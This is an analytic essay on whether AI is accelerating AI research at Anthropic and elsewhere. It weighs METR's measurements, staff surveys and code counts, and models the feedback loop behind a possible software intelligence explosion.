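Surveys are cheaper and can cover all of a researcher's work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and its speed by 3. METR expected the speed estimates to be higher than the value estimates. AI makes it easy to do tasks that weren't worth doing before, and a researcher who produces five charts in the time one used to take hasn't learned five times as much.

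In response to identically worded questions, the participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's trial found a slowdown around the first of these dates. The trial involved different people and work, so its result doesn't contradict the participants' answers, but it does suggest that they are on the high side. METR also had doubts about the size of the answers, partly because its own staff gave low figures.

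Anthropic employees report much larger gains. Todd writes that in February 2026, the company's researchers said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median. The average answer for Mythos was 4 times. According to The Indian Express, users of the most capable internal model were reporting around 12 times by October, double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The October figure comes partly from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae reports that METR considered these very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. METR had similarly criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its coarse questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Todd describes a survey of only 18 researchers, in which one thought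 that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold productivity gain would mean if it were literally true. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present position and one in which it had no AI, but every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour without tiring. This speedup would apply to meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. The post calls an effect of this size very unlikely.

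Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought 1.6 was more accurate. Todd estimated that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, because research also needs compute. Both gave these estimates before METR's visit. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi, and after METR published its report, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, starting from METR's doubling of overall progress. She estimates that this would require a labour uplift of roughly 10, meaning that people get about 10 times as much done with AI as without it. She finds this surprisingly close to the uplift of 12 that staff report. The agreement deserves only some weight, because she calls her own figure very uncertain and METR had already considered the surveys when it judged that AI could be causing a doubling.

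The surveys are better evidence of the direction of change than of the size of the speedup. The gains reported at Anthropic rose with each new model, and employees' tendency to overrate their tools would have to have grown just as quickly to explain the whole increase.

### Counting code and automated work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the eightfold rise in merged code, but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa still tries to use it to estimate a minimum gain. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025. Every standard economic model he applies then implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

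The assumption is the main source of doubt. If an AI writes two lines where a careful engineer would have written one, half of the increase is padding, and code that later needs repair is worth even less. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

Anthropic also says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code. Tom's Hardware relays two further company figures. On the hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

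These are large changes in what the models can do, but a 52-fold gain is possible only where the original code leaves a lot of room for improvement. A company that has already tuned its real training code could not expect a similar gain. All these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

Claude was "leading" about a quarter of Anthropic's research by August. That share seems closer to a measure of automation than lines of code, but by itself it implies only a small uplift. If Claude did a quarter of the work entirely on its own and gave people no help with the rest, they would have a third more time for the remaining work, an uplift of about 1.3. If the true uplift is much larger, most of it must come from help with the work that people still lead. That fits the staff's description of AI as mainly an assistant.

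### Has the pace kept rising?

A company can double its pace once and then keep to the new pace, or it can keep getting faster, as people who fear a runaway expect. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the evidence did not show runaway acceleration. Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and expects progress that is incredibly rapid by the standards of almost any other technology.

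Naam gives three reasons why AI may speed up research only a little despite striking numbers about its contribution: real research is harder than benchmarks, returns diminish sharply, and keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He also reads OpenAI's data as a sign that the self-improvement loop is weak, and estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

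Mythos shows why people can disagree about similar scores. Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, but well ahead of trend on Anthropic's. A commenter on his post explains that both readings use the same Anthropic data, which Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was roughly where one would expect the best model to be in that faster-moving field, though it was a large jump from Anthropic's own earlier models. METR's two figures, 1.9 and 1.4, differ in the same direction.

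Naam published before METR's report and could not have seen the unreleased models. Their scores make it hard to argue that nothing has sped up at Anthropic, but they are much weaker evidence against his doubts about a runaway. In nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's line bends once and is roughly straight on either side, and METR has about a year of scores after the bend, all from one company. The report's signs that some growth rates were still rising are too slight to settle the question. Naam says that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so he could be doing the same.

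The table compares the main results. The first three rows concern the overall pace of progress, and most of the later rows concern people or tasks, so a 4 in a later row does not contradict a 2 in the first three.

| Measure | Number | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, against its own earlier rate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Too high if the earlier period was unusually slow or Mythos was a one-off jump; too low if real-world effects outgrow the scores |
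| The same growth, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Too low if rivals tune their models more to benchmarks |
| The same growth, after Ord's allowance for a larger training run | About 1.4 times | Too low if it leaves similar jumps in the earlier period |
| AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration | About 80% | Unknown, because the main evidence is redacted |
| Time per task in the 2025 trial | 19% longer with AI | Out of date; experienced open-source developers only |
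| Time per task in the follow-up trial | Shorter with AI, by an uncertain amount | Gain too low, because developers withheld the work that AI helps most |
| Self-reported value of work, spring 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Probably too high |
| Self-reported speed of work, spring 2026 | 3 times | Too high as a measure of value |
| Self-reported productivity at Anthropic | 2 times in February, 4 for Mythos, 12 in October | Too high; small or informal samples |
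| Code merged per person at Anthropic | 8 times | Too high as a measure of productivity |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes | Over 80% | Says little about speed; unaudited |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | About a quarter | Says little about speed; Anthropic's own models did the rating |

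## From faster tasks to faster progress

Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity, while METR measured the company's progress at only 1.9 times its old pace. Employees may have exaggerated, but much of the gap would remain even if they had all answered accurately. AI speeds up some parts of a research project far more than others, and research is only one of the things that improve models.

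Gains of around 12 times occur on single tasks. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time people spent. The tasks went about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. However, the transcripts cover only the jobs staff chose to give the agent, and people tend to choose the ones it does well. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, the method gives an upper bound on the gain in productivity.

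### Amdahl's law

When one part of a job gets faster, the rest of the job limits how much time that saves. Amdahl's law gives the size of the limit. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors would speed up only those parts of a program that several processors could work on at once. The law in its general form is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved task took, and s is how many times faster that task has become. If coding took half the time, making it instant would only double the speed of the whole job.

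As an illustration, suppose a researcher needs ten days to take an idea from the first line of code to a reviewed result.

| Stage | Without AI | Coding 12 times faster | Deciding time also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 days | 0.33 days | 0.33 days |
| Waiting for experiments | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Deciding what to try | 2 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| Reviewing | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
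| Total | 10 days | 6.33 days | 5.33 days |
| Overall speed-up | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Even instant coding would raise the speed-up only from 1.6 to 1.7, because the other six days would remain. Once coding is 12 times faster, help with decisions saves more time than any further improvement in coding. Halving the deciding time saves a day, while making the coding instant would save a third of a day.

Suppose the employees' figure of 12 is right for everything they do, including thinking and reviewing. Their seven days of work shrink to just over half a day, but the experiments still take three days, so the cycle runs 2.8 times as fast. For research to go 12 times as fast, the entire cycle would have to take only 20 hours.

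The example understates the speedup in one way, since researchers do other work while an experiment runs. If they could always fill the wait with another project, only the seven days of work would limit their pace, and 12-fold faster coding would make them 2.1 times as fast. The company would then need enough computing power for the extra experiments, or those experiments would wait in a longer queue.

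The example may also underestimate how long review takes. METR reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes it examined, all of which had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. If checking AI's code and results took three days instead of one, the gain from 12-fold faster coding would fall from 1.6 to 1.2.

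### What training compute adds

Companies improve AI systems with better algorithms and more training compute, and in the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, these two together determine what a system can do. AI assistance speeds up the search for better algorithms but doesn't supply more chips, so the gain shrinks again between faster research and faster overall progress.

Because the two sources of progress multiply each other, it is easiest to add their natural logarithms. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which adds ln 3, or 1.1. Training compute grows about 4.5-fold, which adds 1.5. Together they add 2.6 a year. If algorithmic progress runs *a* times as fast as before and compute keeps its old pace, then:

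progress multiplier = (1.1 × *a* + 1.5) / 2.6

Doubling algorithmic progress therefore multiplies total progress by only 1.4. To double total progress, algorithmic progress has to run about 3.4 times as fast. If coding 12 times as fast gave every researcher in the company the speed-up of 1.9 from the last column of the table, and algorithms improved in proportion, the company's overall pace would rise by a factor of about 1.4.

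The figure of 3.4 depends somewhat on the assumed split between algorithms and compute. It was 3 in the example from Anthropic's policy, where the two grow equally fast, and it is about 3.6 if algorithms improve only 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, which makes the two harder to separate than they are in the formula. If that remains true, a company may not be able to triple its algorithmic progress while its compute grows only at the old rate.

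METR's total of 1.9 would require algorithms to improve about 3.1 times as fast, if training compute kept its old pace. That is close to the limit of 3.3 for faster human work in the ten-day cycle, where three days of waiting would remain even if AI did everything else instantly. Either the invented cycle gives too much time to waiting, or AI does more than save researchers time. It might also help them choose more informative experiments or get the same answer from a smaller one.

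*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026), a post that urges governments to consider slowing AI development, suggests that an overall speed-up of 2 may soon become 4 and then 8. But even an overall speed-up of 4 would require algorithms to improve 8.1 times as fast, given the growth rates above.

### Cheap labour and scarce judgement

Amdahl's law treats the stages of a project as fixed. But a researcher who can produce code with almost no effort might use it to avoid some of the other work, for instance by building a tool that checks results automatically. How much of the other work coding can replace depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other.

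Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, below 1 they are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. A common formula, the constant-elasticity production function, is:

research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The quantities of code and other work both start at 1, and β is the weight of coding. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to Cobb–Douglas, in which output is code^β × (other work)^(1 − β).

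Suppose coding has a weight of one half, the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same. Output rises 3.95 times if σ is 3, and 2.83 times if σ is 1. If σ is 0.25, output rises only 1.26 times, and more code would add almost nothing. Two people who agree on AI's coding ability could therefore still disagree by a factor of three about its value to research, because they assume different values of σ.

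Human judgement may be the scarce complement to AI in a laboratory. AI agents can write and run a hundred variations of an experiment cheaply, but if only one scientist can tell which results deserve a follow-up, the next hundred add much less than the first. That scientist's time becomes more valuable as the agents become cheaper. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, if AI can help with some parts of research but lacks "taste" for the rest, a shortage of people makes better AI less effective at improving algorithms, and buying more compute to run AI researchers brings diminishing gains.

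People can partly relieve a bottleneck by using the time AI saves them to work on it. An engineer who no longer writes code by hand can spend more time reviewing it, but someone hired to write code may not be good at choosing research directions.

### From code to finished software

Software development offers a large test of these ideas because each stage leaves a public record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The data run from 2022 to 2026 and cover three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

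The gains shrank at nearly every stage. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, but only 2.8 times as many commits (sets of related changes saved together), the study's main measure of coding activity. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes them strong complements. Demirer and colleagues show that in such a chain, even unlimited output from an early stage brings a limited gain at the end unless AI also fully takes over the later stages. A tool that helps a little with releases can therefore be worth more than one that helps a lot with writing code, because its benefit passes through fewer human bottlenecks.

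Demand for the finished programs grew even less. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces the economists examined and barely changed in the fourth, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to find users, and the data can't separate these explanations.

Developers in this study chose when to adopt AI, and they may be more likely to try a new tool just before a busy period. The economists matched people on their earlier activity and checked that adopting non-AI tools did not produce the same pattern. Both steps make the shrinking gains hard to dismiss, though a count of releases doesn't measure the size or quality of each one.

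The figure of 1.3 is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because the study leaves out software that firms build only for their own use, and an AI company doesn't have to find customers for an internal training tool. But the company's staff still have to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide whether a result is real. Research may have even tighter bottlenecks than app development, because experiments also need compute.

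### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

Kwa draws a more optimistic conclusion from Anthropic's code. He starts with the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor, assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and supposes that AI gives no help with anything else. The Cobb–Douglas formula then gives:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The exponent is the share of researchers' time that went into coding. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he admits to substantial uncertainty about it. The share could be lower and the uplift would still exceed 2, as long as coding took more than a third of their time, because eight to the power of one third is 2.

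Kwa next considers the elasticity, which nobody has measured at Anthropic. He finds that its value hardly changes the uplift when researchers can move their time to wherever it is most useful. The answer depended heavily on the elasticity in the earlier example, where the amounts of other work were fixed.

With an elasticity of 0.5, an eightfold rise in code means that AI made coding about 23 times faster and that researchers cut coding to 17 per cent of their time. That leaves them many more hours for other work, so the uplift is 2.75. With an elasticity of 3, coding is only 4.2 times faster, but it is so useful that researchers spend 95 per cent of their time on it, and the uplift is 3.07. The two estimates are close because 8 is near the square of *e*, about 7.4, where small changes in the elasticity have almost no effect on the estimate.

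This derivation is mathematically correct, but it assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is the best use of their time. If the other half of the job were a strict bottleneck, a sensible researcher would never produce more than twice as much code as before. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence that no such bottleneck exists. A sceptic can instead conclude that researchers are writing a lot of code that their research doesn't need.

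The GitHub results give the sceptic some support. With the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimate, Kwa's equations imply that coding at Anthropic is about 270 times faster and fills less than 2 per cent of researchers' time, which is hard to believe. Either many of the new lines are worth little, or Anthropic's code is a much better substitute for other work than code on GitHub, which is possible because the two models describe different kinds of work. Kwa's simple formula would also predict a 4.2-fold rise in output from the 17.3-fold rise in lines on GitHub, if coding had the same weight there, but releases rose only 1.3-fold.

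The ten-day cycle raises the same doubt. If projects go 1.6 times as fast while code grows eightfold, each project contains five times as much code as before. Some of the extra code may make experiments more ambitious, and some may be for convenience. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check, and diagramming how all of a project's tasks depend on each other.

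He tests two weaknesses. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. To correct for padding, he uses METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Both corrections together reduce the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. The padding estimate comes from only ten developers and older models, and its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 2.6.

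Kwa replies that padding can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, so later increases can't come mainly from replacing concise human code with wordier AI code. This argument works well against padding but does little to rule out unnecessary code, which becomes more tempting as each new model makes code easier to produce. If AI wrote 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose and half of that code were useless, the uplift would be about 1.6.

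AI's help with work other than coding raises the estimate. If AI made that work just 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's 2.83 would become 3.2. Anthropic's staff use Claude for more than code, so some allowance for this seems fair. An uplift above 2 is therefore plausible, as Kwa says, but the code count alone can't establish it. His central estimate is about 2.5.

Even an uplift of that size would not double the company's progress. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that accounts for both compute and labour. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and a doubling takes an uplift of 3.5. Cotra estimates that a doubling takes an uplift of roughly 10, and training compute may explain most of the difference. If Greenblatt's rule describes only algorithmic progress, algorithms must improve 3.4 times as fast to double total progress, which takes an uplift of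 about 9.

### Research taste

Researchers often distinguish running an experiment from knowing which one to run. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

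Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having ideas and executing them, and many of them expected AI to struggle more with having ideas. Some called the missing ability creativity, and others called it "research taste", a feel for which experiments are worth doing. Two thought instead that AI can already produce any number of ideas, and that the hard part is validation, or telling the good ideas from the bad.

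One doctoral student explained why this might stay difficult. Many research ideas are mediocre, and a few matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ones in advance, and a model trained on past research tends to learn what is typical. It also has few exceptional ideas to learn from, since a field may produce only a handful in a decade.

A professor in the same study saw no such obstacle. He described much of AI research as an enormous search through design choices, which AI could carry out with enough compute, improving its own performance along the way. A researcher at a frontier company thought a model that is really good at coding is already most of the way to being good at AI research. The same researcher expected models to eventually judge their own answers well enough that human time would stop being a constraint.

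The counts are at best a rough guide to opinion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and asked early participants to recommend others. A single author sorted the answers into themes. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5, but people who didn't mention a limit may still expect it. The interviews took place just before Anthropic's benchmark scores began to rise faster.

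Linch reads that later acceleration as strong evidence that AI research is more like mathematics, which has well-defined problems, than like running a business. If so, taste matters less than most interviewees thought. But people still led the research that METR examined, so Anthropic's pace may have doubled with people still supplying the taste.

The professor's search could replace some of that taste even if AI never acquires it. A company can test all ten ideas instead of choosing the most promising one, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that people already do something similar with Claude. In the ten-day cycle, this would remove most of the two days spent deciding, but it would take ten experiments to learn what a scientist with good judgement might have learned from one or two.

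## The feedback loop and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration

When AI helps researchers find better algorithms, those algorithms make better AI, which then gives more help. An estimate of today's uplift covers one turn of this loop. A forecast for several years ahead also depends on how much further gain each gain produces, and whether that amount grows or shrinks from one turn to the next.

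### Ideas get harder to find

Most models of the loop build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. In Jones's model, new ideas depend on how much research people do and on how much they already know. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A. With R for research effort, the model is:

yearly gain in A = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

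The exponent λ (lambda) describes how gains scale with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the gain. If it is below 1, doubling the effort brings less than double, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. At any higher value, the team's percentage gain shrinks as A rises. Shrinking gains are normal in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research.

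Growth stays steady if effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The ratio of the two growth rates is then the returns to research:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ / β

If r is 1, a company that triples its effort every year also triples its efficiency every year. If r is 2, its efficiency rises ninefold every year.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, efficiency is tripling every year, and the company then stops adding researchers and chips. The next doubling of efficiency takes about 11 months and the one after it about 22, because each doubling requires a gain twice as large as the last and the team works no faster. Without AI's help, progress in algorithms slows unless companies keep adding researchers and chips.

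### Adding AI's contribution

AI creates a feedback loop because research effort now depends partly on the technology that the research improves. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these links.

Suppose a company improves its algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent, and this raises its best model's ECI score by 0.065 points. If each ECI point adds 9 per cent to research effort, effort rises by about 0.59 per cent. With r at 1, that extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 0.59 per cent. The loop strength, L, is therefore 0.59. In general:

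L = r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency)

Efficiency here is on a natural-log scale, so a 1 per cent gain is about 0.01 of a unit, and 0.065 points per 1 per cent gain equals 6.5 points per unit.

Acceleration sustains itself if L is above 1. In Jones's formula, dividing the yearly gain by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β. Suppose A rises by 1 per cent and AI's help then raises R by x per cent. The top of the fraction rises by λx per cent and the bottom by β per cent, so growth speeds up only if λx is greater than β. Since r is λ / β and L is r times x, this is the same as L being greater than 1.

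In this version of the loop, AI speeds up its own progress only through better algorithms. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in a fuller model, but they expect it to work more slowly.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of two of the three links and calculate how strong the third would have to be for L to reach 1. They set r at 1 because efficiency and frontier companies' staff and chips were all roughly tripling each year. They base their figure of 6.5 ECI points per unit of efficiency on Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with compute. Each ECI point would then have to add 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.

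Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its coding agent. Studies at the time did not clearly show any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported being four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives the L of 0.59. On these figures, the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

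Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration "very loose" and treat it as a first draft. They think the link from capability back to algorithmic progress is the most uncertain, and they do not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

**Returns to research.** Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The illustrative table assumes that effort triples each year and varies only the growth of efficiency.

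| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Effort needed per ECI point for L = 1 | L at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.22 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value used) | 1 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.23 |

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The tenfold estimate, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in 2026, would reverse the conclusion and put L above 1 already. But combining it with a tripling of effort may be wrong. If AI has added 9 per cent to effort for each ECI point, and scores have risen by 15 points a year, AI alone has multiplied effort by 3.6 a year. With the growth in staff and chips included, effort would have grown about 11-fold a year, and r would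 fall back to just below 1. The tenfold estimate is therefore alarming only if most of the gain came without much help from AI.

Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation properly, because it requires knowing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so the old assumption about effort is probably out of date, at least at OpenAI.

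**Effort per ECI point.** The 9 per cent figure relies on a survey answer that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. It also combines what staff said about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model. If the true gain over the 16 points was 2.5-fold, Kwa's central estimate for coding agents, each point adds about 6 per cent and L is just under 0.4.

Research effort also includes experiments, so it rises by less than people's productivity does. If people supply a third of the effort and their work becomes four times as productive, total effort rises only 1.6-fold under the Cobb–Douglas formula. Each point then adds 3 per cent, and L is about 0.2.

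Research spending offers another way to estimate this link. If companies spend their money sensibly, the share that goes to running AI researchers shows how much a few more would add to total research effort. Data from 2023 on how quality trades off against numbers suggest that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the same quality. For one point to add 15 per cent to total effort, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of all research spending. Companies do not publish this share, but it seems very unlikely to be that large already. The estimate may understate what a point is worth now, because the data predate AI agents that can do hours of work.

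An average over 16 points can also hide a link that is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. The effect of the next point matters more for a forecast than the average does. With r at 1, the loop is self-sustaining if research effort doubles about every 4.5 points. Staff reported a twofold gain with Opus 4.6 and a fourfold gain with Mythos. If both estimates were right and applied to all research effort, the loop would have been self-sustaining between the two models as long as they were less than about 4.5 points apart.

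Cunningham and colleagues consider the number of ECI points gained per unit of efficiency the best-measured link in the feedback loop, and a rough check supports them. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, a value of 6.5 predicts a rise of 17 ECI points a year. Epoch AI has measured about 15.

The value depends, though, on the assumption that a gain in efficiency is as good as an equal gain in training compute. That may be false if many new algorithms help only in very large training runs. Efficiency grew faster at frontier scale than at small scale in the first two rows of the table, which suggests that many do. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until the company bought more chips.

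Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason not to assume this would continue. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to huge runs because they kept getting more chips. If they stopped getting more, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as academic laboratories with little compute already do.

### What a loop below 1 does to the pace

A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still make progress much faster. The algebra below is illustrative and extends the model of Cunningham and colleagues.

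Let G be the pace at which capability would grow if only people, chips and other outside inputs drove it. With AI's help the pace is g. If r and the other links stay constant, AI's contribution to capability growth settles at L × g, so:

g = G + L × g

g = G / (1 − L)

Following a single gain around the loop gives the same result. With L at 0.5, a gain of 1 point brings another half a point, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches 2 points. The third column of the next table still uses r = 1 and 6.5 points per unit of efficiency.

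| L | Final pace compared with no loop | Rise in effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 4.6% |
| 0.59 | 2.4 times | 9% |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 12.3% |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 13.8% |
| 0.95 | 20 times | 14.6% |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating | 15.4% or more |

This is a moderate takeoff in mathematical form. AI speeds up progress, but the new pace then levels off, and growth in people, chips and money still drives it. The sample question's range of 1.5 to 10 times corresponds to an L between 1/3 and 0.9.

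The pace takes time to level off because researchers have to find better algorithms before anyone can use them. If λ and β are both 1, and the loop switches on when efficiency is tripling and training compute is growing 4.5-fold each year, the pace gets halfway to its final value in about 10 months for an L of 0.59 and 15 months for an L of 0.9. If λ and β are both 0.5, r is still 1, but these times double.

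When L is close to 1, small differences in it have a large effect on the final pace. If an ECI point adds 13.8 per cent to research effort rather than 12.3 per cent, the final pace doubles, from 5 times to 10. Nobody can measure the value of a point to within 1.5 percentage points, and the plausible range for Anthropic runs from about 3 per cent to well above 9. A forecaster can say with some confidence that an L of 0.3 brings a modest speed-up, but if L might be 0.8 or 0.95, the forecast has to be a very wide range.

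METR's assessment of Anthropic offers a partial check on L. If the whole rise to 1.9 times the old pace came from the loop, and the pace had already levelled off, L would be 0.47. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would put L closer to 0.4. Both figures are too low if the pace is still rising. Both are also well above the L of 0.2 that follows from counting people as a third of research effort, which suggests that AI helps Anthropic more than that calculation allows.

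The formula multiplies the pace that outside inputs would give on their own. If G fell by half because staff and compute grew more slowly, an L of 0.59 would leave progress only about 1.2 times as fast as the old trend. L also may not stay constant. If each new model helps more than the last, L could rise through all the values in the table, and a forecaster who saw only the first two years could mistake the middle of an acceleration for a new steady pace.

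### The case for a software-driven explosion

People who expect a much faster takeoff mostly accept that the loop is below 1 today. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that it is. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They disagree with the moderate forecast about what would happen once AI could do all the research.

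Expert-level AI would greatly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). On a test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which they count as a researcher's workday. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present systems, which may be wrong at first. If it cost a hundred times as much, the central estimate would be 200,000.

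Better software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the next step with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At the start, the available chips can run one AI researcher, which produces one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the AI's running efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

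Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two researchers need three months for the next six papers, and four researchers then need 4.5 months for the next 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two researchers finish in 1.5 months, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to r = 1.

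Under full automation, AI researchers supply all the research effort. If 1 per cent more efficiency lets a company run 1 per cent more of them, research effort also rises by 1 per cent. The two links through capability then multiply to 1, instead of 0.59 in the calibration for today, so L equals r. Whether progress runs away depends on whether r is above 1.

There is a fair amount of evidence that r is above 1. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI analysis of computer vision, in which AI learns to recognise images, with a central estimate of 1.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson argue that better methods of adapting a model after its main training could as much as double r, and that new abilities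 could plausibly double it again. Their best guess was about 1 to 4, which they cut to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

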